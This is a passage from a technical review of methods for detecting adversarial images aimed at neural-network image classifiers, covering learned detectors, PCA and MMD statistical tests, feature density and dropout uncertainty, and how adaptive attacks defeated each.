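To explain why such small changes are detectable, Metzen and colleagues followed Tanay and Griffin in supposing that an attack moves an image off the data manifold towards a nearby decision boundary, and that a detector can learn the directions of these moves. But there may be many ways to change an image so that the classifier errs, and the detector can generalise only if the attack's changes follow a regular pattern.

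FGSM's uniform steps and JSMA's few large changes each leave a recognisable pattern. The detectors' failures on smaller ε and unfamiliar attacks suggest that they learned these patterns more than features common to all adversarial images. An adaptive attacker can choose a change that misleads the classifier without leaving the pattern.

The detector is also a neural network, trained by gradient descent on the same kind of data as the classifier, and an attacker can follow its gradient just as they follow the classifier's. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from a second network were the least effective of those they tested. This did not surprise them, since if adversarial examples can fool one network, they can presumably fool two.

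Metzen and colleagues had expected some protection because only a small subset of the images that fool the classifier also fool the detector, but an attacker needs just one such image close to the original. As a simplified example, suppose that a change of length a fools the classifier but triggers the detector, and that a further change of length b, at right angles to the first, would fool the detector without affecting the label. The combined change has length √(a² + b²). Even if b equals a, the total distortion rises by only 41%. The 34% increase for Metzen and colleagues' detector would correspond to a b of about 0.9a.

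Adding more detectors is one possible response. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes a system with a detector on every intermediate layer. Its accuracy, averaged over four well-known attacks, was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another. However, an adaptive attacker could add every detector to the attack's objective.

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) reports that natural and adversarial images that share a label overlap in an ordinary classifier's feature space, which makes the adversarial ones hard to detect. The paper proposes training the network to place them in separate clusters, and claims that the resulting detector works against adaptive attackers with full access.

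A detector can also mistake harmless data for an attack if the data differ from its training examples. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested a detector trained on simulated particle collisions, some of them adversarially altered. At strict thresholds, it flagged about 20% of real, unaltered collisions. The paper used the detector to check whether real data behave like adversarial examples, not to stop attackers, but a security system with that false alarm rate would be hard to use.

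### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) extended the idea behind dynamic training. They considered existing detectors useful only against attackers who did not know about them, and proposed a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image 7, the system runs the detector for 7s to determine whether the image is a natural 7 or something else altered to make the classifier label it 7.

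The detector hₖ for class k learns by minimising

E[ max L(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ] + E[ L(hₖ(x′), 1) ]

The first average is over images x from other classes, and the maximum is over all changes δ up to a fixed size. The second average is over natural images x′ of class k. L is the loss, with 0 standing for "adversarial" and 1 for "natural". The training is asymmetrical because the attack alters only images from other classes. For the detector of 7s, the attack changes every 3 in the training set in the way that most increases the probability the detector assigns to its being a natural 7, and the detector learns to reject the result.

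In principle, δ should also make the classifier give the label k. Yin and colleagues dropped this requirement, which can raise the maximum but not lower it. The detector therefore trains against every change that would fool both networks, along with many that would fool only the detector. Yin and colleagues searched for the maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), which is closely related to the basic iterative method.

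They then attacked the classifier alone, the detectors alone, and both together. Carlini and Wagner's combined objective tended to get stuck, with the classifier's label switching back and forth while the detector kept rejecting the image. Yin and colleagues replaced it with a simpler rule that targets the classifier if it still labels the image correctly and otherwise targets only the detectors. For their best models, they reported a mean L2 distortion of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with previous bests of 3.68 and 1.1. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 1.5 is equivalent to changing each colour value by about seven steps out of 255.

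Yin and colleagues described this as a performance guarantee against attackers with limited distortion, but their evidence was experimental. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change. Its settings also mattered, since a step size that had produced a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in earlier work did not produce robust detectors. They tested the trained detectors against PGD with much stronger settings and found no significant loss in performance. This suggests that the detectors are robust to PGD, but they may not be robust to other attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later re-evaluated the method as one of thirteen defences.

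The detectors could also classify images without the original classifier. Yin and colleagues ran all of them on an image and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score, rejecting the image if that score was too low. Their attempt to make detection withstand adaptive attacks had thus produced a robust classifier, although detection was supposed to avoid the harder problem of building one.

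## Do statistical tests separate adversarial from natural images?

Some researchers chose a statistic in advance and measured how far images departed from natural data, instead of training a detector on known attacks. They hoped this would also work on new attacks, because such a statistic does not depend on one attack. The early proposals used either principal component analysis (PCA), mostly to score single images, or two-sample tests, which compare sets of images.

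### Principal components of the pixels

PCA starts by treating each image as a point in pixel space and subtracting the average image. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on, until there are as many components as pixel values. An image's coefficient on a component is its position along that direction. Natural images vary a lot along the early components and very little along the last ones, so if an attack pushes an image off the data manifold, it makes sense to look for the change in the image's coefficients on the last components.

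Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for anomalies in an image's low-variance principal components. They first "whitened" the coefficients, dividing each by its standard deviation over the training images. If natural images have a standard deviation of 0.001 along some component, moving an image by 0.01 in that direction changes its whitened coefficient by 10. Their anomaly score was the variance of an image's last whitened coefficients, starting from the 700th of 784 on MNIST, the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and the 10,000th on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

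Adversarial images usually had higher variance than natural images. Against FGSM, the AUC was 100% on all three datasets. Against an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added a penalty to the iterative attack that kept the variance within one standard deviation of its average for natural images. The constrained attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They still thought future attacks might bypass the detector completely, and suggested combining several detectors so that an attacker would have to make more noticeable changes.

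Hendrycks and Gimpel had seen this happen with another of their detectors, which used the classifier's softmax probabilities. An attack that stops when the wrong class reaches about 50% leaves the classifier less confident than it is on most natural images. When they required the attack to produce typical probabilities on CIFAR-10, it still succeeded for 83% of images, but the L2 distortion rose from 0.43 to 1.38.

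### The border of an MNIST digit

Carlini and Wagner repeated the PCA experiment on MNIST with their own attack and again found that natural and adversarial images had similar coefficients on the first components but very different ones on the last. They then looked for the cause of this difference.

Each MNIST digit sits in the centre of a larger blank grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last principal components consist mainly of these border pixels, and the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack makes some border pixels slightly grey because nothing penalises such changes. Whitening then divides that small change by a standard deviation of almost zero. This probably explains why every FGSM image from MNIST in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations above the natural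 average.

The detector had therefore learned mostly about MNIST and very little about adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. This is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 92.8% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for the same dataset. The attacks may explain the discrepancy, since the C&W attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The statistics also differed, as Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of the coefficients, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel used the variance of the whitened coefficients.

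The explanation also suggests that an attack can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the first k components. Because the components are orthogonal, this leaves every later coefficient the same as in the natural image, so a score computed from those coefficients doesn't change. Hendrycks and Gimpel's attempt let the search alter these extremely sensitive coefficients and then penalised it for doing so, which may be why it failed.

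Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proposed training the classifier itself on only the first few components, so that an attacker would gain nothing by changing the others. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers and found that the most robust, which used 25 components, took nearly three times as much distortion to fool as one that used all 784. It was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, the usual kind for images.

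### Principal components of the hidden layers

Li and Li applied PCA to the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers rather than to pixels, which are a poor description of what an image shows. At each convolutional layer, they trained a linear classifier to separate natural from adversarial images by their PCA coefficients. They arranged these classifiers in a cascade that accepts an image only if every stage accepts it.

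A cascade needs stages that almost never reject a natural image, because each stage adds its false positives to those of earlier stages. In Li and Li's tests on ImageNet, the first stage caught 80% of the images made with Szegedy and colleagues' original attack and rejected no natural ones.

The result didn't carry over to the C&W attack. Even after Carlini and Wagner trained the cascade on C&W images, its first stage caught only 62% of them on MNIST while rejecting 37% of natural images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and rejected 40%. The full cascade rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the roughly 90% expected from five independent stages that each reject 37%. These results are for the oblivious attacker.

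### Comparing two sets of images

A small difference that is invisible in one image may become clear across many. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The defender keeps a reference set of natural images, collects a batch of new ones, and starts from the null hypothesis that both sets have the same distribution. Researchers who tried this on adversarial images mostly measured the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

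MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

P is the distribution of natural images and Q the distribution that the batch came from. The images x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

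The formula compares how similar images are within each distribution with how similar they are across the two. If the average similarity is 0.30 within P, 0.34 within Q and 0.28 between them, then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if P and Q are the same, so MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, given enough images.

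Two finite sets will rarely give exactly zero, even when they come from the same distribution. A permutation test estimates how large a value chance alone would produce:

1. Compute the MMD between the reference set and the batch.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between the shuffled sets, and repeat the shuffle many times.
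4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as the one observed in the first step.

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles reach the observed value, the p-value is 0.012. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test rejects this batch. It will also reject about 5% of natural batches. A test's power is its true positive rate.

The test gives one result for the whole batch and can't identify which images in it are adversarial, so Grosse and colleagues also trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. The test also isn't well suited to rare attacks. Suppose again that a system receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and tests them in 20,000 batches of 50. At most 100 batches contain an adversarial image, usually just one, while the 5% threshold produces about 1,000 false alarms.

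### Early success and failure

Grosse and colleagues first measured MMD on MNIST with a Gaussian kernel, averaging over sets of 1,000 images. The distance between natural test images and training images was 0.105. FGSM raised this to 0.281 at ε = 0.07 and to 0.603 at ε = 0.275. JSMA, which changes few pixels, raised it only to 0.14, and an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image left it at 0.1. Mirroring the digits, which is not an attack, raised it to 0.306, so MMD also responds to harmless changes in the data.

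They then ran the test on 200 random batches of each size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected all 200. On MNIST, this took batches of 50 images for FGSM at ε = 0.275, 100 for JSMA, and only 10 for an attack on a linear classifier. Even batches of 500 were not enough to confidently detect the decision-tree attack. Testing each digit class separately reduced the number for JSMA to 50. The test accepted about 95% of natural batches, as expected at a threshold of 0.05.

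Carlini and Wagner checked that the MMD test accepted natural images and then gave it C&W images, again from the oblivious attacker. It did not reject a set of 100 on MNIST, or even 10,000 on CIFAR-10, the full test set. They considered MMD one of the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data, and concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

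A Gaussian kernel on pixels depends only on the distances between images, which helps explain the failure. If two CIFAR-10 images are 10 units apart, moving one of them by 0.169, the average distortion of the C&W attack on that dataset, changes the distance by at most 1.7%. A move at right angles to the line between them changes it by just over 0.01%. The same move has a large effect on the classifier because the classifier is sensitive to particular directions, whereas the kernel treats all directions alike.

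### A kernel that uses the classifier's features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that the earlier studies had misused MMD by applying a Gaussian kernel to pixels, not tuning its bandwidth, and assuming that adversarial images are independent of one another.

Their own kernel compares images partly by the classifier's features:

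k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · s(x, y) + ε₀] · q(x, y)

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features of the second-to-last layer, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. The number ε₀, between 0 and 1, gives the pixels some influence even when the features differ completely, so MMD is still zero only for identical distributions. The test tunes ε₀ and both bandwidths on part of the incoming batch, choosing the values that make MMD² largest relative to its estimated standard deviation. It then applies the tuned kernel to the rest.

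A permutation test assumes that images are independent, which they aren't if, for example, an attacker makes several adversarial images from one photograph. When Gao and colleagues gave the test dependent images, its false positive rate rose above 5%. According to them, the 2017 test missed the C&W images because of its kernel and how the kernel was tuned. Dependence can't explain those misses, because it makes a test reject too often.

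To handle dependence, they replaced the shuffles with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by random weights. Each weight has a correlation of e^(−1/l) with the one before, and they chose the l that brought the false positive rate on natural data closest to 5%. This was l = 0.2, which gives a correlation below 0.01. The weights were therefore almost independent, so the better kernel probably contributed much more to the results than the correction for dependence.

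On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues tested batches of 500 images from six attacks, with no colour value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. The old Gaussian test failed again, and the new one had the highest power of all the tests they compared. Its false positive rate was 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the intended 5%. The new test still worked when the adversarial images came from a different network than the one that supplied the features, which Gao and colleagues attributed to transfer between networks.

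These images could be altered more than the ones that had defeated MMD in 2017. A limit of 8 steps per colour value allows an L2 distortion of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, about ten times the 0.169 that the original C&W attack needed, and the new experiments used a C&W variant that worked within this looser limit. The new kernel is clearly better, since the old one failed on the larger changes too, but the experiments don't show whether it would detect the smaller ones.

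Gao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the test. They reasoned that this attacker could not target the tuned kernel, because the test retunes it on every batch, so they attacked a version with fixed settings. When they used PGD to minimise the test statistic alone, 89.08% of the resulting images fooled the classifier. When they also raised the classifier's loss, only 61.34% did. They report that the test still detected the images from both attacks.

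The second figure should probably have been higher than the first, because only the second attack was explicitly designed to fool the classifier. It was lower, which suggests that the combined objective was poorly balanced, a problem that had already made other detectors look stronger than they were. The argument about fresh tuning is also weaker than it sounds, because the attacker chooses the images in the batch and could run the same tuning procedure on them, much as a partly informed attacker trains a substitute for a detector.

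The applications Gao and colleagues had in mind suit a test of whole batches. For instance, a company that buys labelled images from several contractors could check each delivery for adversarial images before training on it. The company can wait until it has 500 images, and it can refuse a delivery without knowing which images are adversarial.

### The expected perturbation score

A system that must act on each image as it arrives can't wait for a batch. Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to single images using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Such a model can estimate which small change would make an image more probable. More exactly, it estimates the gradient of the logarithm of the image's probability density, which statisticians call the score. This score is different from a detector's anomaly score.

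One such gradient gives little information about a single image. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the image at various strengths and estimate the gradient each time, which in effect gives them many observations from one image. They call the average of these gradients the expected perturbation score, and their detector uses MMD to compare it with the scores of natural images.

Unlike a permutation test, this detector does not explicitly control the false positive rate. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) also describe it in *USAD* as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that themselves use a diffusion model. They returned to testing batches and tried to make them smaller.

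### Spread and stability

Zhou and colleagues reran Gao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 against PGD, which changed each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. The test rejected 83.2% of adversarial batches of 50 images, but only 29.2% of batches of 10. They attributed the drop to MMD, which mainly responds to a shift in the average position of the images in the kernel's space. Adversarial images may differ more in how widely they scatter around that average, and MMD is unlikely to detect this difference in a small batch.

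Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed two other statistics, both computed from the classifier's features. One compares the spread of the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is

V = 1 − E[k(f(x), f(x′))]

where f(x) stands for the features of x, and x and x′ are two different images from the set. If the average similarity is 0.8 among natural images and 0.6 in the batch, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4. The statistic is their squared difference, 0.04.

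The other statistic measures how stable an image's features are under random noise. Zhou and colleagues add noise to each image many times, record how its features vary and which of them vary together, and use MMD to compare these records between the two sets. They expected adversarial images to be less stable because such images tend to lie near a decision boundary. Their full test, USAD, combines both statistics, giving less weight to information the two share, and applies a permutation test to the result.

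They also attacked each test with a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the test's statistic. The table gives the share of adversarial batches that each test rejected at a threshold of 0.05.

| Test | PGD, 10 images | PGD, 50 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Stability only | 48.6% | 100% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
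| Both (USAD) | 100% | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

Spread detected adversarial images perfectly until the attacker took it into account, when it became a weak signal. Stability weakened less, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it is harder for an attacker to restore while keeping the image misclassified. Combining the two was most effective. This is encouraging, but the detector's designers ran the attack themselves, and a limit of 4 steps still allows about five times the L2 distortion that the C&W attack needed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

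An attacker can also dilute the batch simply by sending adversarial images slowly enough for natural ones to arrive in between. When 10 of 50 images were adversarial and the attacker used ordinary PGD, USAD rejected 35% of the batches. The spread statistic alone rejected 77.8%, so the combination was not always better. Gao and colleagues' test rejected 5.2%, about the same as for purely natural batches. The defender can respond with larger batches, but would lose the quick detection that USAD was meant to provide.

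Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test, like MMD, detects a difference in distribution rather than an attack itself. A harmless change in the incoming images, such as one caused by a new camera, could also trigger it if the change altered the spread or stability of the images' features.

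## Do feature density and model uncertainty give adversarial images away?

Feinman and colleagues combined a density score and an uncertainty score, both of which can be computed for one image at a time. They expected an adversarial image to have low density, high uncertainty or both. Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017, density was the hardest to evade on MNIST and uncertainty was the hardest on CIFAR-10.

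### Density among the training images

Suppose the classifier labels an image x as a 7. The detector takes the features of x from the last hidden layer, written φ(x), and compares them with the features of the n training images of 7s:

K(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Each term is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, much like the one in the MMD test, but it compares features instead of pixels. Apart from a constant factor, K(x) is a kernel density estimate. The detector rejects x if K(x) is below a threshold.

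With a bandwidth of 1 and three training images whose features lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 1 from those of the new image, the contributions are 0.779, 0.368 and 0.368, and their average, K, is 0.505. If the distances are 2, 2 and 3, the contributions are 0.018, 0.018 and 0.0001, and K is 0.012. A detector that rejects images with K below 0.1 would accept the new image in the first case and reject it in the second.

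Carlini and Wagner's paper omits the minus sign from this formula, which must be a misprint. They describe a detector that rejects images with low scores. Without the minus sign, the first image scores about 2.2 and the second 2,737, so the detector would reject the typical image and accept the isolated one.

If the bandwidth is too small, the density has a spike at every training image, and ordinary new images fall into the gaps between spikes. If it is too large, the density barely drops outside the class. Feinman and colleagues suggest the usual remedy of picking the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable.

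Feinman and colleagues also tracked the density of a few MNIST digits through each step of the basic iterative method. The density among training images of the correct digit fell while the density among images of the wrong digit rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the label changed. They expected an attack to move an image towards the wrong class but not into it. The detector depends on the image staying outside the wrong class, and their experiment doesn't establish that it will when an attacker is trying to move it inside.

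### Disagreement under dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally it applies only during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on afterwards, ran each image through the network T = 50 times, and measured how much the predictions varied:

U(x) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖yₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) · Σₜ yₜ‖²

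Here yₜ is the list of class probabilities from pass t. The score adds up the variance of each class's probability over the passes.

Suppose there are two classes and five passes, and each pass assigns probability 1 to one class. Every ‖yₜ‖² is then 1, so the first term is 1. If three passes predict one class and two predict the other, the average prediction is (0.6, 0.4), whose squared length is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The uncertainty is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. If all five passes agree, the second term is also 1 and the uncertainty is 0.

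The score is also 0 if every pass returns (0.6, 0.4), even though neither class then has a high probability. This is because the score measures how much the outputs of the network's random versions differ, not how confident each version is.

The justification comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Training narrows this to a posterior distribution over weights that fit the data, and the network averages its predictions over that posterior. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but predict different things far from it, so disagreement should be a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Earlier theoretical work had shown that dropout approximates this kind of model, with each random pass acting as one draw from the posterior.

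### Good averages and one bad result

Feinman and colleagues tested the scores against FGSM, JSMA, a version of the C&W attack that limits the number of changed pixels, and two versions of the basic iterative method. One version stopped at the first wrong label, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps that took most images well past the decision boundary. For every adversarial image, they also made a noisy one with a random change of about the same size, and counted rejecting a noisy image as an error.

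A logistic regression, which learns one weight for each score and returns a probability, combined the two. It learned the weights from adversarial images made by all these attacks. So although neither score depends on a particular attack, the combined detector had seen examples of everything in the test. These were its AUCs:

| Dataset | FGSM | Iterative, stopped at boundary | Iterative, far past boundary | JSMA | C&W | All attacks |
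|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 85.5% |
| SVHN | 89.0% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

Feinman and colleagues described both scores as reliable indicators, but another of their results should have been a warning. On CIFAR-10, 83.4% of the adversarial images that stopped at the boundary had higher uncertainty than the natural images they came from, but only 4.0% of those pushed far past it did. On MNIST, the share fell from 99.2% to 60.7%.

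The likely explanation is that random versions of the network disagree about images near the decision boundary but agree on the wrong label for images deep inside the wrong class, perhaps more than they agreed on the right label before the attack. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) later reported that dropout uncertainty follows attack strength only when confidence is low and the prediction is starting to change.

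The combined detector still did well on the CIFAR-10 images far past the boundary because the density score fell for 98.8% of them. But the attack was not designed to keep the density score high, and it had already defeated the uncertainty score unintentionally by running for longer than it needed to.

### The break of the density score

Carlini and Wagner first tested the density score against their own attack, without adapting the attack to evade it. The score detected the adversarial images on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the natural images they came from. Any threshold that rejected one of these would also reject the natural image it came from, so they concluded that the score could not work on CIFAR-10.

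Feinman and colleagues had found almost the reverse on the same dataset, where density fell for 92.4% of C&W images. The two experiments used different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues' version changed a few pixels by a lot, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.70, sixteen times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's version needed on an unprotected network. The classifiers also differed, with accuracies of 82.6% and 91.5%. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences. I suspect the distortion matters most, because a large change is more likely to disturb the features in ways unrelated to the label.

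On MNIST, an attacker has to adapt to evade the density score. Carlini and Wagner succeeded by adding a penalty for low density to their attack, but this raised the mean distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the changes. No other detector in the study forced as large an increase on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the density score being in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features, since earlier work had found a closely related kind of classifier to be robust on MNIST.

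Keeping the training data secret would not have helped the defender. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated the density from a random sample of 100 training images. They then gave the defender 95% of the training set and the attacker the remaining 5%, and the attack succeeded at the same distortion. A density estimate summarises where a class lies, which can be learned from a small sample of the class.

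### The break of the uncertainty score

The uncertainty score was better at catching an oblivious attacker. With 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02, it detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST and rejected fewer than 1% of natural ones. It caught 75% of C&W images on MNIST and, unusually for the detectors in the study, more on CIFAR-10 (95%).

This was the detector that still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, because of a badly chosen loss. Their second attack left the uncertainty score out of the objective altogether. It added up the ordinary C&W losses over K versions of the network, each with its own fixed pattern of missing activations:

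ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ(x′; Zⱼ), for j from 1 to K

Zⱼ stands for the logits of version j. If every sampled version classifies the image as a 7, versions that the defender draws later will very probably do the same. The passes then agree, so the uncertainty is low even though the attacker never computed it.

This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The mean distortion was 3.68 on MNIST, slightly less than for the density score, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the CIFAR-10 figure as about five times the baseline, but it is 6.5 times the 0.169 they give for the unprotected network elsewhere in the paper. A distortion of 1.1 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about five steps out of 255, which people still could not see.

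### Why randomness cost the attacker most

If 29 of the 30 passes assign probability 1 to the wrong label and one assigns probability 1 to the right label, the uncertainty is 1 − (29/30)² − (1/30)² = 0.064. This is more than three times the threshold of 0.02, so a single correct pass is enough for the detector to flag the image. If every pass is this confident in its label, an image that evades the detector 98% of the time must fool each random version of the network with a probability of about 99.9%.

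An attacker who knows all the weights still doesn't know which activations dropout will remove when the defender runs the network. The image has to work on versions of the network that the attacker has never seen, just as a transferable adversarial example has to work on another model. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that transferable examples need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones, and they gave this as the reason that evading the detector took much more distortion. A detector without randomness doesn't force the attacker to add this extra distortion, because the attacker can test each image against the exact function the defender will use.

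Hiding the network's weights adds little protection. When Carlini and Wagner made adversarial images on one network and tested them on another with different training data, 90% still evaded the defence on MNIST. Raising the mean distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%. They counted the small difference between attacks with and without full access in the defence's favour, because randomness had made the first nearly as hard as the second. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work, especially if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks.

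### Ambiguity and ignorance

Dropout only roughly approximates a Bayesian network, so better estimates of uncertainty might still work where it failed. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that a detector could measure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity that more training data won't resolve, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data like the image, and it is the kind that should increase off the manifold.

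The entropy of the average prediction, H = −Σ p log p, mixes the two. To isolate epistemic uncertainty, Smith and Gal used the mutual information between the weights and the label:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

In the example with five passes, three are certain of one class and two are certain of the other. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.673 and each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so I is 0.673. If every pass instead returns (0.6, 0.4), both terms are 0.673 and I is 0. Smith and Gal expanded the logarithm as a series and found that the leading term is, up to a constant factor, the variance that Feinman and colleagues had used. This gave a principled reason for using the variance as a score, which had seemed rather ad hoc.

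Smith and Gal illustrated the difference between entropy and mutual information by gradually turning one MNIST digit into another in two ways. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, produced intermediate images that looked like ambiguous digits. Blending the pixels directly produced images that didn't look like digits. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information peaked only for the blends. A detector that used entropy would therefore reject ambiguous but natural digits.

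The formula also has a weakness. Because entropy can't be negative, the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. With two classes, if an attack raises the average probability of the wrong label to 99%, that entropy is 0.056, which is then the most the mutual information can be. An attack that produces a confident wrong answer across the random versions of the network therefore also lowers the measured uncertainty. This fits the 4.0% that Feinman and colleagues found for images far past the boundary.

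### A theorem about ideal models

The same inequality can also work for the defender, since a model with high mutual information can't be confident. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) used this to prove that an ideal Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They counted an input as adversarial if the model is confident about it far from any training data, or if a small change turns one confident label into another. With two classes and a tolerance ε of, say, 0.1, "confident" means a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. The proof has four steps:

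1. The ideal model is certain and correct on every training image, and on every transformed version that should keep the same label, such as a digit moved slightly to one side.
2. Its output changes continuously, so around each of these images there is a small ball in which it remains confident of the same label.
3. Outside all the balls, its mutual information is higher than the entropy of a prediction with probability ε.
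4. The entropy of its prediction there must be at least as high, so the probability lies between ε and 1 − ε, and the model is not confident.

Every input is therefore either inside a ball, where the label is right, or outside, where the model in effect answers "don't know".

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is part of the definition of an ideal model. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved such a model exists, only that it would have no adversarial examples if it did. Step 1 matters because a model could meet the other conditions by rejecting everything except its training images. Building in the right transformations lets the balls cover new natural images too, but nobody can list all the transformations that leave a photograph's content unchanged. Gal and Smith use test accuracy as indirect evidence that real networks capture enough of them.

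Gal and Smith then looked for a real network that came close to what the theory requires. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples from the posterior and becomes exact if it runs for long enough, but is practical only for small networks. They made a synthetic dataset of 0s, 1s and 4s from a model whose density they could calculate. On these images, the HMC network was more uncertain where the density was lower, as the theory requires.

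Another test used an iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2. On an ordinary network, the attack changed the label of 97% of images, compared with 3% for random noise. On the HMC network, it changed 32%, compared with 23% for noise. The attack drew a new version of the network for every gradient, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack used many versions, but it did not try to lower the uncertainty. The result is evidence that the HMC network was harder to fool with this attack, but it doesn't show how well a more careful attack would do.

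### Holes in dropout uncertainty

Dropout falls well short of the ideal. In both papers, Smith and Gal used an autoencoder to compress MNIST images to two numbers, which let them draw a map of the possible images and mark the network's uncertainty at every point. Uncertainty was sensible near the data. Further away, the map had holes where the network was confident about meaningless shapes, including one that it classified as a 2. Smith and Gal attributed the holes to the way dropout approximates the posterior, since it tends to cover only one group of plausible weights.

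An attacker can search the map for these holes without gradients. When Gal and Smith tried this, 76% of the meaningless images they generated received a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. However, they generated only 15 images. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights filled some of the holes. With four networks, the success rate of an iterative attack on MNIST fell from 37% to 26% when each pixel could change by 0.1, and from 91% to 79% when each could change by 0.175.

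Smith and Gal also tested uncertainty on photographs of cats and dogs. Mutual information distinguished adversarial images from natural and noisy ones with an AUC of about 0.73 against the basic iterative method, 0.66 against a stronger iterative attack and 0.56 against a single-step one. They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence, because attacks could still succeed with invisible changes.

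In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found three errors in the code behind these modest figures. Information about the test images leaked between members of a batch, the program cropped the noisy images wrongly, and the attack applied the softmax function twice. The last error is easy to make when the attack software expects logits, because a Bayesian network returns probabilities. With two classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 73% and distorts the gradient that the attack follows. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, uncertainty detected adversarial images no better than chance.

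The same mistake had made Bayesian networks look more robust as classifiers than they were. Two earlier papers had reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under an iterative attack. Accuracy fell to 2.2% when Feng and colleagues removed the second softmax, fixed a numerical overflow that had set many gradients to zero, and attacked the average prediction instead of averaging separate gradients.

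### Attacks that lower the uncertainty

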